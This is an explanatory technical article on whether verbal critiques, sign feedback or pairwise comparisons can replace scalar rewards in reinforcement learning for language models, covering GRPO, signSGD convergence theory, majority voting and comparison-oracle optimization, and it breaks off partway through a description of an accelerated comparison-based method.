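# Can directional critiques replace scalar rewards in training AI policies?

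## What rewards, comparisons and critiques tell a learner

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to improve large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward is a single number, or scalar, and may come from a person, another model or an automatic check such as a test suite for code. A critique is feedback in ordinary language, which can include a verdict, an account of a fault or advice on how to do better. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count several hundred papers on learning from such feedback, up from a handful in early 2020. This work raises the question of whether a learner needs the score at all, or only needs to know which way to change.

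### Four replies to a cup of coffee

A customer who finds the coffee too hot can answer the barista in several ways.

| Reply | What the barista learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "4 out of 5" | how good the cup was | what to change, and which way |
| "Worse than yesterday's" | the order of two cups | how good either cup was, and why |
| "The temperature is wrong" | which attribute to change | hotter or cooler |
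| "Make it cooler" | which attribute to change, and which way | how far to go, and how good the cup was |

*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) uses coffee to illustrate two kinds of verbal feedback. Directional feedback indicates how to change the output, as when a complaint that the coffee is too hot calls for a cooler cup. Non-directional feedback identifies an attribute that matters but not which way to change it, which is still more useful than a score. Suppose a barista can increase or decrease five attributes of the coffee (temperature, acidity, roast, sweetness and cream). A score alone leaves ten possible single changes, "the temperature is wrong" leaves two, and "make it cooler" leaves one. The size of the change is still unknown, so the next complaint may be that the coffee is too cold.

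A comparison can imply a direction, but only if the learner remembers the earlier attempt. If a barista is told that a cup of coffee is "worse than yesterday's" and remembers that yesterday's was cooler but otherwise identical, the comparison amounts to "make it cooler". If the two cups also differed in roast and sweetness, the barista cannot tell which difference mattered.

Real critiques usually mix these kinds. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of test environments for agents that learn from language, sorts feedback into reports on current performance, explanations of past behaviour and suggestions for future behaviour. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system for refining scientific proposals, splits each critique into the offending passage, a description of the problem and a corrective edit. The description may say only that "the temperature is wrong", whereas the edit must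 specify the direction of the change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in everyday messages to an AI assistant. "Thanks, looks good" is only a verdict, while "You should have checked the file first" also contains the correction.

### Terms from optimization

A policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each possible output y for an input x. The policies discussed here are mostly language models, whose behaviour depends on parameters θ, often billions of adjustable numbers. Training tries to raise the objective J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], which is the average reward r over inputs and the policy's sampled outputs.

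The gradient ∇J(θ) = (∂J/∂θ₁, …, ∂J/∂θ_d) lists how fast J rises as each of the d parameters increases, so it gives both a direction and a steepness. Sign feedback keeps only the sign of each entry. Optimization theory studies how many questions a method must put to an oracle, a source that answers a fixed type of question. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) defines a zeroth-order oracle as one that returns only the function's value at a chosen point, and a first-order oracle as one that also returns the gradient. A comparison oracle returns less than either, only which of two points is better. Query complexity is the smallest number of questions N that lets some method come within a tolerance ε of the best value, J(θ*) − J(θ_N) ≤ ε, on every function in a given class.

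A direction measured at one point is useful only if it still holds a short distance away. Smoothness guarantees this by limiting how fast the gradient can change: ‖∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for some constant L. A step of length s along the gradient then raises J by at least s‖∇J‖ − Ls²/2. This bound guarantees an improvement when s is below 2‖∇J‖/L, but a longer step may lower J.

Feedback can also be noisy and biased. Let g be an estimate of the gradient ∇J(θ) from one round of feedback. The noise is bounded if the variance of g has a finite limit, E‖g − E[g]‖² ≤ σ². The bias is E[g] − ∇J(θ). Averaging n independent estimates reduces the variance bound to σ²/n but doesn't change the bias. For example, a barista who polls a hundred customers can cancel out the effect of their moods by averaging their answers. But if those customers all like weaker coffee than the rest of the town does,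 the average will still be too weak for the town.

None of this makes optimization easy by itself. Chewi cites a theorem about functions on a d-dimensional cube that assumes only a limit M on how steeply values can change. Any deterministic method that sees only values needs at least ⌊M/2ε⌋^d queries to guarantee a result within ε of the optimum. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 5^d, or almost ten million queries for ten parameters. Variants of the theorem hold even when the method also receives gradients. Direction helps when the function has enough structure for local information to constrain its behavior further away. The standard example is convexity, where the function is shaped like a bowl with a single bottom (or, for an objective to maximize, a dome with a single top).

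### How a reward becomes an update

A reward is a number that a person or a program hands back, with no gradient attached. Policy gradient methods get around this by differentiating the policy instead. For a single input, J is the sum over all outputs of π(y)·r(y), and only π depends on the parameters. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of J equals the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over outputs that the policy itself produces. A developer can therefore sample some outputs, score them and apply the update

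θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇log π(y | x)

where α is the step size and b is a baseline, a reference level for the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reads the formula as two pieces. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the output more likely. The reward minus the baseline is a scalar that sets whether to go that way or the opposite way, and how strongly.

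The baseline reduces noise without adding bias. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and subtracting the same b from every reward for an input leaves the average update unchanged. For example, a coffee machine might have one parameter and start out serving hot and cool cups equally often, with a reward of 1 for cool and 0 for hot. In the simplest (logistic) version, ∇log π is +0.5 for a cool cup and −0.5 for a hot one. Without a baseline, a cool cup moves the parameter by 0.5 and a hot cup does not move it, which averages to 0.25. With b = 0.5, a cool cup gives 0.5 × 0.5 and a hot cup gives (−0.5) × (−0.5), so every cup yields the same step of 0.25 towards cooler coffee. Even a plain reward thus becomes a direction for the parameters, because it sets the sign and size of a step along the policy's own derivative.

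Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that Lambert traces to the paper *DeepSeekMath*, takes its baseline from a group of outputs to the same prompt. It samples G outputs, scores them, and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

which takes the place of r − b for every token of that output. Adding a constant to all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does doubling them. What survives is each output's standing among its peers, which is already close to a comparison. When rewards only separate right from wrong, the advantage depends on nothing but the share of correct outputs, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows. One correct answer in a group of eight receives about +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With four of each, the values are +1 and −1.

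If all eight outputs score the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for groups that are all wrong or all right, and reports that such groups are common in practice. *ExTra* (2026) adds that if the developer uses a KL penalty, which holds the policy close to an earlier version of itself, only that penalty contributes to the update. If a policy succeeds with probability p, all N outputs in a group get the same score with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N, a formula that *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies to answers revised after feedback. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01, so learning stalls on the hardest problems, where a hint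 would help most.

When all eight outputs in a group fail, the update is zero because GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces that mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct output always counts +1 and a wrong one −1. Eight failures then produce a nonzero update, which makes those failures less likely and raises the chance that at least one output in a group succeeds. But the update still does not identify the right answer among all the other outputs the model might write.

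### Rewards of one bit

Many rewards for language models carry very little information. They record only whether a program passed its tests, or which of two answers a rater preferred. Song and colleagues describe the usual signal as a single bit per attempt. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average.

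Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that the information in a policy gradient update stays roughly constant however long the attempt, whereas in supervised learning, where the model imitates worked examples, it grows with the number of tokens. In one of the company's experiments, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits, a tenth of the number of parameters in the smallest add-on it trained. Longer tasks provide less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers pass/fail tasks that take over a million tokens, where the model receives less than one bit per million tokens it writes.

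However, a signal with more bits is not necessarily better. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the one bit from a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants, while most of the bits in ordinary text prediction concern something else. The argument also applies to critiques. A page of comments on a proof's style may contain thousands of bits but no information about whether the proof is correct.

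The difference between rewards and critiques therefore doesn't depend on whether feedback comes in numbers or words. The comment "Worse than yesterday's" carries one bit. Cheng and colleagues note that the sentence "You've received a reward of X" turns ordinary reinforcement learning into a case of learning from language. A gradient consists entirely of numbers, yet it is as directional as feedback can be. A written critique can also lose its direction when it is converted into a training signal. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how far they compress a critique, from those that keep the full text to those that keep a single scalar. If a judge explains that answer A beats answer B because it handles an edge case, and the developer trains on the pair alone, the training data keeps the ranking without the reason for it.

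### From a described behaviour to a weight

Feedback can give a direction at several levels:

- a parameter: this weight should go up
- a token: this word should have been less likely here
- a whole output: this answer should be more likely
- a described behaviour: check the file before you edit it

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so its feedback applies to the output as a whole. Human critics mostly describe behaviour. No critic says whether each weight should increase or decrease, because a model with eight billion parameters would need eight billion such directions, and nobody can work them out by reading an answer. A training method therefore has to translate critiques into weight changes.

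Calculus handles the last stage. Once it is clear which tokens should become more or less likely, automatic differentiation works out the change to every parameter. Getting from a described behaviour to tokens takes an interpreter, and in recent systems the interpreter is often the model under training. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a small example. They asked a model for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and answered its code with "Don't include n." The same model then reread its code with this remark in view, and the researchers computed for each token

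A = log π(token | question, feedback) − log π(token | question)

where both probabilities also take account of the tokens already written. The value stayed near zero for most of the code and turned negative at a few tokens, so the model had located the error without seeing a correct solution. Training then moves the model, without the remark, towards what it does with the remark. This is self-distillation.

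The translation can fail. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) observes that the feedback-reading copy of the model is not trained to interpret critiques and relies on whatever ability it already has. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), the procedure makes sense only if the copy with the feedback is better aligned with the task reward than the copy without it. A model that misreads one kind of remark will probably misread it the same way each time. This is bias in the sense used above, so more remarks of the same kind will not average it away.

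### Three senses of "substitute"

The claim that critiques can replace rewards may mean that no score is used to update the policy or the text. It may instead mean that no score or comparison is used to choose among candidates, or that no score is used in the final evaluation of whether the method worked. A system can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), only the rewriting step does without a score. A language model rewrites a text, such as a prompt, using accumulated critiques. The new version then replaces the current best only if an evaluator prefers it. In the experiments on prompts, the final prompt is chosen by its accuracy on validation examples and tested on fresh ones. The optimizer that Nie and colleagues tested on poem-writing prompts likewise keeps a new prompt only if its average reward is at least as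 high as that of the old one. LLF-Bench goes further because its agents learn from language without using rewards, although the environment still returns a reward for evaluation.

The method of Hübotter and colleagues is harder to classify. Its loss function contains no reward, but when one attempt at a problem passes the tests, the copy of the model that reads feedback is shown that attempt as a sample solution for the failed ones. A pass/fail result therefore determines what the update learns from.

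Scores are hardest to give up in evaluation. J is an average reward by definition, and to report that a policy has improved is to report that J, or a stand-in for it, went up. The learner does not have to see that number. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* allows the reward to stay unknown to the learning algorithm throughout training, with critiques as the only guidance. Someone outside the training loop still needs to measure the policy, or at least compare it before and after training, to find out whether the critiques improved it.

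## Improving a policy from signs alone

A learner can update its parameters from sign feedback alone, without seeing a score. The basic method is signSGD, which Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied as a way to save bandwidth when many machines train one network. Each machine computes a full gradient but sends only the sign for each parameter, which takes one bit instead of 32. These systems discard magnitudes they have already computed, but the central guarantee holds for signs from any source. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (Safaryan and Richtárik, 2019) extends the theory to a "stochastic sign oracle", which takes the current parameters and returns +1 or −1 for each.

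### The gain from one step

Let g_i be the true slope of J in parameter i, and s_i the reported sign. signSGD moves every parameter by the same amount η, the step size:

θ_i ← θ_i + η s_i

If J is L-smooth, the step raises J by at least η Σ g_i s_i − (L/2)η² Σ s_i². Every s_i² is 1, so the last sum is d, the number of parameters. If the sign is right with probability p_i, then g_i s_i is |g_i| with that probability and −|g_i| otherwise, which averages to (2p_i − 1)|g_i|. Hence

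expected improvement ≥ η Σ (2p_i − 1)|g_i| − Lη²d/2

The factor 2p_i − 1 is 1 for a sign that is always right, 0 for a coin flip and negative for a sign that is usually wrong. Because of the factor |g_i|, sign errors reduce the improvement more on steep parameters than on flat ones. The subtracted term allows for curvature. It grows with d because every step moves all the parameters, including those that did not need to change.

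If S is the sum Σ (2p_i − 1)|g_i|, the bound is positive for any η below 2S/(Ld) and largest at η = S/(Ld), where it guarantees a gain of S²/(2Ld). For example, a coffee machine might have five settings, each with a slope of 0.2, and L = 1. With perfect signs, S = 1, the best step is 0.2 and the guaranteed gain is 0.1. With signs that are right 60% of the time, S = 0.2, the best step is 0.04 and the guaranteed gain is 0.004, which is 25 times smaller.

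The learner can't calculate this best step, because S depends on slopes that the signs do not reveal. It has to fix the step sizes in advance. If Δ is the gap between the starting value of J and its highest possible value, the total gain over K steps cannot exceed Δ, so with a constant step size

average S ≤ Δ/(ηK) + Lηd/2

The first term vanishes as K grows but the second does not, so the learner ends up near a flat point without converging to it. Safaryan and Richtárik make the second term vanish too by setting the step size at step k proportional to 1/√k. S then falls roughly as 1/√K. If the number of steps is fixed beforehand, the best constant step size brings the average S below ε within about 2LdΔ/ε² queries, each of which returns d signs. If each query returned the sign for only one parameter, the learner would need d times as many queries.

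Safaryan and Richtárik also analyse a variant that keeps a step only if it does not make the objective worse. This improves the bound slightly, but it reintroduces a comparison between the old parameters and the new ones.

These guarantees concern the slope of J, so they show that training leads to a point where J is flat. That point may be a local maximum rather than the best policy.

The bound contains the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes, because each parameter moves the same distance η and so contributes η|g_i|. In a gradient step, parameter i moves by ηg_i and contributes ηg_i², so the usual theory uses the Euclidean length ‖g‖₂. The ℓ1 norm lies between ‖g‖₂ and √d‖g‖₂, so driving it to zero drives every slope to zero.

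With no noise, the best guaranteed gain is ‖g‖₁²/(2Ld) for a sign step and ‖g‖₂²/(2L) for a gradient step. Bernstein and colleagues call the ratio of the first to the second, ‖g‖₁²/(d‖g‖₂²), the density of the gradient. It is 1 when all slopes are equally steep and close to 1/d when a single slope dominates. If only one of a thousand parameters matters much, most of a sign step's movement is in the other 999. Under ordinary smoothness, exact signs therefore never have a better guarantee than the exact gradient, and any advantage for signs must come from uneven curvature or noise.

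### Right more than half the time

S is positive if every sign is right more than half the time. Safaryan and Richtárik's main assumption is that p_i > ½ for every parameter whose slope is not zero. They do not require unbiased estimates or limited variance. A source that exaggerates every slope tenfold can still meet the condition, because exaggeration does not change the signs. A step can still produce a gain on average when a few signs fail the condition, but those parameters will tend to move in the wrong direction.

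Safaryan and Richtárik give several situations in which the condition holds, all for unbiased estimates with standard deviation σ_i:

- If the noise is symmetric with a single peak, like a bell curve, then p_i ≥ ½ + ½|g_i|/(|g_i| + √3σ_i). Noise ten times as large as the slope still leaves the sign right at least 52.7% of the time.
- If the variance is at most c_i g_i², so that noise shrinks along with the slope, the sign of an average of τ estimates is right with probability at least 1 − c_i/τ. More than 2c_i estimates are enough.
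- For other noise, a large enough average also works, but the required number grows as the slope approaches zero.

Some evidence suggests that gradient noise in neural networks is symmetric. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured gradient estimates for three randomly chosen weights while training an image classifier. They found the distributions close to symmetric, with a single peak. Each estimate was an average over 128 images, and averages tend towards a bell curve. This supports the assumption of symmetric noise for computed gradients, but not for a single written critique, which isn't an average.

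Missing the threshold even slightly can stop a learner from reaching the minimum. Safaryan and Richtárik examine a counterexample from *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019). In one version, the task is to minimize the average of (1.1x₁ − 0.9x₂)² and (−0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂)², which is zero only at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Each query picks one of the two squares at random and returns its slopes. At the point (1, 1) these are (0.44, −0.36) or (−0.36, 0.44), with an average of (0.04, 0.04), so both numbers should fall. But each reported sign is right exactly half the time, and the two signs always disagree. Every step therefore raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount, so x₁ + x₂ always stays at 2, whatever the step sizes. The signs are equally useless throughout a cone of points that includes (1, 1), and outside the cone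 they push the learner back towards it.

SignSGD can also get stuck in the same way when the function isn't smooth, even if it receives exact slopes. Karimireddy and colleagues show this with the function ε|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| for a small ε, which has a sharp crease. The steep sides of the crease determine both signs, so the gentle slope along its floor never affects them.

### Why bounded noise is not enough

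Limiting the variance of a slope estimate does not ensure that its sign is right more than half the time. Karimireddy and colleagues use an estimate that is +4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its mean is +0.25 and its variance is under 5, yet its sign is wrong three times in four.

Suppose one customer in four gains four points of enjoyment for each degree the coffee is warmed, while the other three lose one point each. Warmer coffee raises average enjoyment by a quarter of a point per degree, but three customers out of four will ask for cooler coffee. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves in proportion to the estimated slope, gains η/16 per step on average here, while signSGD loses η/8. The two papers by Bernstein and colleagues contain a more lopsided case. The estimated slope is +50 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 4.1 but its sign is wrong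 nine times in ten.

The slope estimates in these examples are unbiased. Taking signs introduces the bias, so it matters whether the learner averages before or after that step. If it averages 25 of the +4 and −1 estimates and then takes the sign, it gets the right direction 62% of the time, or 85% with 100 estimates. If it takes the sign of each of the 25 estimates and then follows the majority, it is right 0.3% of the time, and adding more signs makes it wrong even more often.

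Karimireddy and colleagues repair signSGD with error feedback, which keeps track of what the signs left out. At each step the learner

1. adds the stored remainder e to the scaled gradient estimate, p = ηĝ + e
2. moves every parameter by the average absolute size of the entries in p, using each entry's sign for the direction
3. stores the difference between p and this move as the new e

In the counterexample with the two squares, the estimate (0.44, −0.36) leads to a move of (0.40, −0.40), in units of η, and leaves a remainder of (0.04, 0.04), which is the direction that plain signSGD ignores. The estimate (−0.36, 0.44) adds another (0.04, 0.04). If η is small, the accumulated remainder outweighs the opposing entry after about ten steps, and both numbers then move in the right direction. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for smooth functions the method converges at the same leading rate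 as SGD, if the squared size of the gradient estimates has a bounded average. In their tests on image classification, it matched SGD while cutting communication by a factor of about 64.

Error feedback needs the full estimate ĝ to calculate the remainder, so it works for a machine that compresses its own gradient but not for a learner that receives only signs.

Another repair encodes the size of a slope in how often each sign appears. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sign that is +1 with probability (R + v)/(2R), where v is the estimated slope and R is an upper limit on its size. With R = 4, the customer who strongly prefers warmer coffee always asks for it, while each of the others asks for cooler coffee only five times in eight. About 53% of the answers are then for warmer coffee, which satisfies the more-than-half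 condition. *StoSignSGD* (2026) also adds randomness to the signs. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Tao, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that StoSignSGD adapts the amount of randomness separately for each parameter and fixes the failure on functions with creases. The learner receives only bits, but the source must have an estimate of each slope and randomize the sign accordingly, which ordinary critics do not do.

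### Majority votes

When signs do meet the condition, a learner can make them more reliable by asking several judges and following the majority. If the judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three judges, 85% with 25, and 95% with about 65. The number of judges needed rises steeply as each judge's accuracy approaches 50%.

| Accuracy of one judgement | Independent judgements for a 95% accurate majority |
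|---|---|
| 70% | about 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |

Safaryan and Richtárik prove that the majority's error falls exponentially with the number of judges, so S quickly approaches its noise-free value ‖g‖₁. They also show that an even number of judges does no better than the odd number just below it, because of ties.

Using a vote to raise accuracy from 60% to 95% takes 65 times as many judgements but raises the best guaranteed gain per step only about 20-fold. The gain depends on the square of 2p − 1, which rises from 0.2 to 0.9. By this measure, 65 small steps on single judgements have a better guarantee than one large step on a vote. Voting makes more sense when judges can answer at the same time and each update is slow or takes a lot of compute.

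The figures in the table assume that the judges make errors independently. If 65 judges are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. Partly shared errors also limit the majority's accuracy. Suppose a shared misconception misleads every judge on 20% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 75% of the time. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall, but adding more judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. Whether real critics share errors in this way has to be tested.

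A minority of faulty judges does less damage. In the majority-vote paper, Bernstein and colleagues prove convergence when a fraction α < ½ of the machines send random or inverted signs, provided the faulty machines choose how to distort their estimates before seeing them. The noise term in the convergence bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), which is 5 when 40% of the machines are faulty. With ordinary gradient averaging, one machine that sends an enormous gradient can ruin the model.

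When judges have different objectives, the learner also can't tell from signs alone which average of those objectives to optimize. Safaryan and Richtárik point out that multiplying one judge's objective by 100 can move the optimum of the average without changing any sign that judge reports. A correction to their paper restricts the guarantee for one of its methods to sources that share a single objective, because the original proof assumed this without stating it.

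### Batches and momentum

Much of the research on signSGD tries to prove convergence without assuming that every sign is right more than half the time. One way is to average a batch of estimates and then take the sign. Bernstein and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong sign by σ_i/(√n|g_i|) for a batch of n. Their batches are as large as the total number of steps, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient falls as N^(−1/4), where N is the total number of gradient estimates. Halving the norm therefore takes 16 times as many estimates. Their later majority-vote paper shows that one estimate per step is enough if the noise is symmetric with a single peak.

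Momentum spreads the averaging over time. The version of signSGD with momentum, called Signum, keeps a running average m of past estimates and follows its sign:

m ← βm + (1 − β)ĝ, then θ ← θ + η sign(m)

Jiang and colleagues prove that this method reaches the rate T^(−1/4) after T steps, with a fixed batch size and no assumption about the noise except bounded variance. In their argument, m_i can have the wrong sign only if it differs from g_i by at least |g_i|. The harm from wrong signs is therefore no greater than the total error in m, and a slow average keeps this error small. They give each new estimate a weight of about T^(−1/2) and use steps of about T^(−3/4). Over a million steps, the average then spans roughly the last thousand, during which each parameter moves by at most about 0.03. Because the objective is smooth, estimates from such nearby points are still useful.

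The T^(−1/4) rate assumes a separate smoothness constant for each parameter. If all parameters share one constant L, the rate becomes d^(1/2)T^(−1/4), compared with dT^(−1/4) in earlier work, so the number of estimates needed for accuracy ε drops from order d⁴/ε⁴ to d²/ε⁴. Jiang and colleagues argue that the remaining √d is a natural result of using the ℓ1 norm, which is about √d times the Euclidean length when slopes are similar in size.

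Momentum also helps when J is less smooth than the standard theory assumes. Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD* that in transformers, the networks behind most language models, curvature tends to increase with the size of the gradient, and by different amounts for different parameters. Gradient descent with a constant step size can then need a number of steps proportional to the steepest slope it might meet. Signum avoids this dependence because its steps are the same length however steep the slope is.

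Batching and momentum average the estimates before they are reduced to signs. A learner that receives only signs can average the signs, but this will not correct the errors caused by skewed noise.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Gradient noise in language models is often heavy-tailed, with extreme values common enough to make the variance infinite. Researchers then assume only that the average of |noise|^κ is finite for some κ between 1 and 2, where κ = 2 is the usual assumption of bounded variance. Signs suit this setting because the penalty Lη²d/2 in the one-step bound does not depend on the noise. The matching penalty for SGD contains the average squared length of the gradient estimate, which is infinite when the variance is. One extreme estimate can therefore move SGD's parameters very far, while signSGD still moves each parameter by η.

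Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues prove in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) that signSGD with batches needs on the order of ε^(−(3κ−2)/(κ−1)) estimates to reach accuracy ε, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d. The result holds with high probability for a single run, not just on average over many. Halving ε multiplies the number of estimates by 16 when κ = 2, by 32 when κ = 1.5 and by 256 when κ = 1.2.

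If the noise is also symmetric with one peak, majority voting restores the ε^(−4) rate for every κ above 1, and heavier tails increase only the constant factor. This matters more to a learner with no access to magnitudes, because the vote uses only signs.

Kornilov and colleagues also trained a language model with 130 million parameters and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Signum reached 18.37, compared with 18.67 for the widely used optimizer AdamW, 18.95 for SGD with momentum and a cap on gradient length, and 19.28 for SGD with momentum and every gradient rescaled to the same length.

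Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, prove the equivalent rate T^(−(κ−1)/(3κ−2)) for Signum and the related optimizer Lion, and remove the explicit dependence on d. They also allow the noise to grow with the gradient, as it did when they trained GPT-2. *Open Problem* (2026) says this rate is the best possible in T and that nobody has yet established whether AdamW can match it. The theory therefore explains why sign-based updates work despite heavy-tailed noise, but does not yet prove that they beat AdamW.

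### When signs do better than SGD

With ordinary smoothness and bounded variance, no method that uses noisy gradients can improve on SGD's worst-case rate of order ε^(−4), so signSGD can do better only on problems with some further structure. Bernstein and colleagues describe the most favorable case, in which many parameters have useful slopes but a few are extremely noisy. SGD then moves the noisy parameters at random unless its step size is very small, whereas signSGD moves them no further than the others. SGD should do better in the opposite case, where a few slopes matter and noise or curvature affects every parameter.

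Tao and colleagues turn this into matching upper and lower bounds. They measure smoothness by the largest change in any one parameter, which suits steps of equal size, and define

χ = d‖σ‖₂² / ‖σ‖₁²

where σ lists the noise level of each parameter. χ is 1 when the noise is uniform and d when it affects a single parameter. Compared with signSGD, the part of the cost that comes from noise is at least χ times as large for SGD on the hardest functions in this class, up to a constant. With 100 parameters and all the noise in one of them, that is a factor of 100. With uniform noise, the factor disappears. In these bounds signSGD takes the sign of a batch average, so they describe a learner that has magnitudes available.

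The experiments fit the theory. For a small image classifier, the noise became more uniform across parameters during training, and SGD reached a lower training loss than signSGD. For two language models learning to predict text, the noise was much less uniform, and signSGD reached the lower loss.

This advantage may not carry over to training policies with rewards. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD with AdamW, a close relative of Signum, in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. With an 8-billion-parameter model limited to about 3,000 tokens per answer, SGD averaged 55.8% on six benchmarks and AdamW averaged 55.6%. On coding tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SGD's first-attempt success rate was 8.7 percentage points higher than AdamW's.

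Mukherjee and colleagues also found almost no alignment between the current gradient and the running average of earlier ones, with a cosine similarity of −0.007 compared with 0.997 in supervised training. They attribute this to the policy changing the data it learns from, although very noisy gradients would also produce a value near zero. Either way, a short running average would do little to help a sign-based learner. They did not test signSGD, so it remains open whether signs are better or worse than full gradients for training policies.

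## Improving a policy from comparisons

Many judges can tell which of two candidates is better, though few could give the sign of every slope. A comparison oracle reports which of two parameter settings, θ and θ′, has the higher J. Some classic search methods use only these comparisons, such as the Nelder–Mead method, which compares a small group of candidate points to decide how to move them. But as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons*, Nelder–Mead can settle at a point that isn't flat, even on a smooth bowl-shaped function. Methods with better guarantees use comparisons to estimate the direction of the gradient.

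### From comparisons to a direction

Let u be a direction in parameter space with length 1, and let s be the slope of J along u. If J is L-smooth, a small move δ along u changes the objective by

J(θ + δu) − J(θ) = δs + error, where |error| ≤ Lδ²/2

If |s| is above Lδ/2, the error cannot change the sign of the result, so comparing θ + δu with θ shows whether J rises or falls along u. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, this works for every slope steeper than 0.005. A smaller δ would work for flatter slopes too, but it brings the two values of J closer together. Even with δ = 0.01, they differ by only 0.00005 to 0.00015 at a slope of 0.01. A human judge probably can't rank values that close, although an exact oracle can.

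One comparison along each parameter gives the d signs that signSGD uses. Comparisons can reveal more because the learner can choose any u, including one that changes several parameters at once. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) uses a three-stage routine adapted from a note by Zhang and Li that later became part of *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (2024).

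1. Find the sign of each slope.
2. Find the parameter with the steepest slope in a knockout tournament. To compare two parameters, move one uphill and the other downhill by the same amount. If J rises, the first slope is steeper.
3. Find the ratio of every other slope to the steepest one by repeated halving.

For example, the quality of a machine's coffee might have a slope of 0.4 for temperature and 0.28 for sweetness, so the ratio of the sweetness slope to the temperature slope is 0.7. The learner raises sweetness slightly and lowers temperature by half as much. The coffee improves because 0.28 − 0.5 × 0.4 is positive, and the learner can infer that the ratio is above 0.5. Lowering temperature by 0.75 times as much makes the coffee worse, so the ratio is below 0.75. A third test, at 0.625, improves the coffee, so the ratio is above 0.625. Each further comparison halves the remaining interval.

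The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d, and to the logarithm of the accuracy. With 100 parameters, 1,585 comparisons give a unit vector within 0.005 of the true direction, and each further decimal place takes about 330 more. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) reports that earlier work has shown that no method can improve on this order of growth when the required error is small.

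Exact comparisons can't determine the gradient's length, no matter how many there are. The objectives J and 2J rank every pair of points the same way, but the gradient of 2J is twice as long.

In *Dueling Convex Optimization*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) use a noisier estimate of the direction that needs only one comparison. They pick a random direction u, compare θ + δu with θ − δu, and move towards the winner. On average this move points along the gradient, but any single move is mostly perpendicular to it. With 100 parameters, the component along the gradient averages only about 8% of the move's length.

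### Doing without the gradient's length

Ordinary gradient ascent moves by ∇J/L, so its steps get shorter as the slope flattens near the top. A learner that receives only the direction has to set its step length some other way. Saha and colleagues use short steps of fixed length and keep track of the best point so far. They assume a smooth, dome-shaped objective.

The number of queries needed depends on A = LR²/ε, where R bounds the distance from the starting point to the best one and ε is the acceptable shortfall in J. The starting value is at most LR²/2 below the maximum, so A = 100 means reducing the largest possible initial shortfall 50-fold. Saha and colleagues' method needs on the order of dA comparisons. With exact values, accelerated gradient methods need only about d√A queries, but their steps depend on the gradient's length. Zhang and Li asked whether comparisons could also support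 acceleration, and Richtárik and Mahran proved in November 2026 that they can.

Their method remembers the starting point θ₀ and a vector m, which begins at zero. In each round, the learner

1. estimates the unit direction n of the gradient at the current point and adds it to m
2. searches along the line from the current point in direction n for the highest point, p
3. searches the plane that contains θ₀, p and the direction m for its highest point, which becomes the new current point

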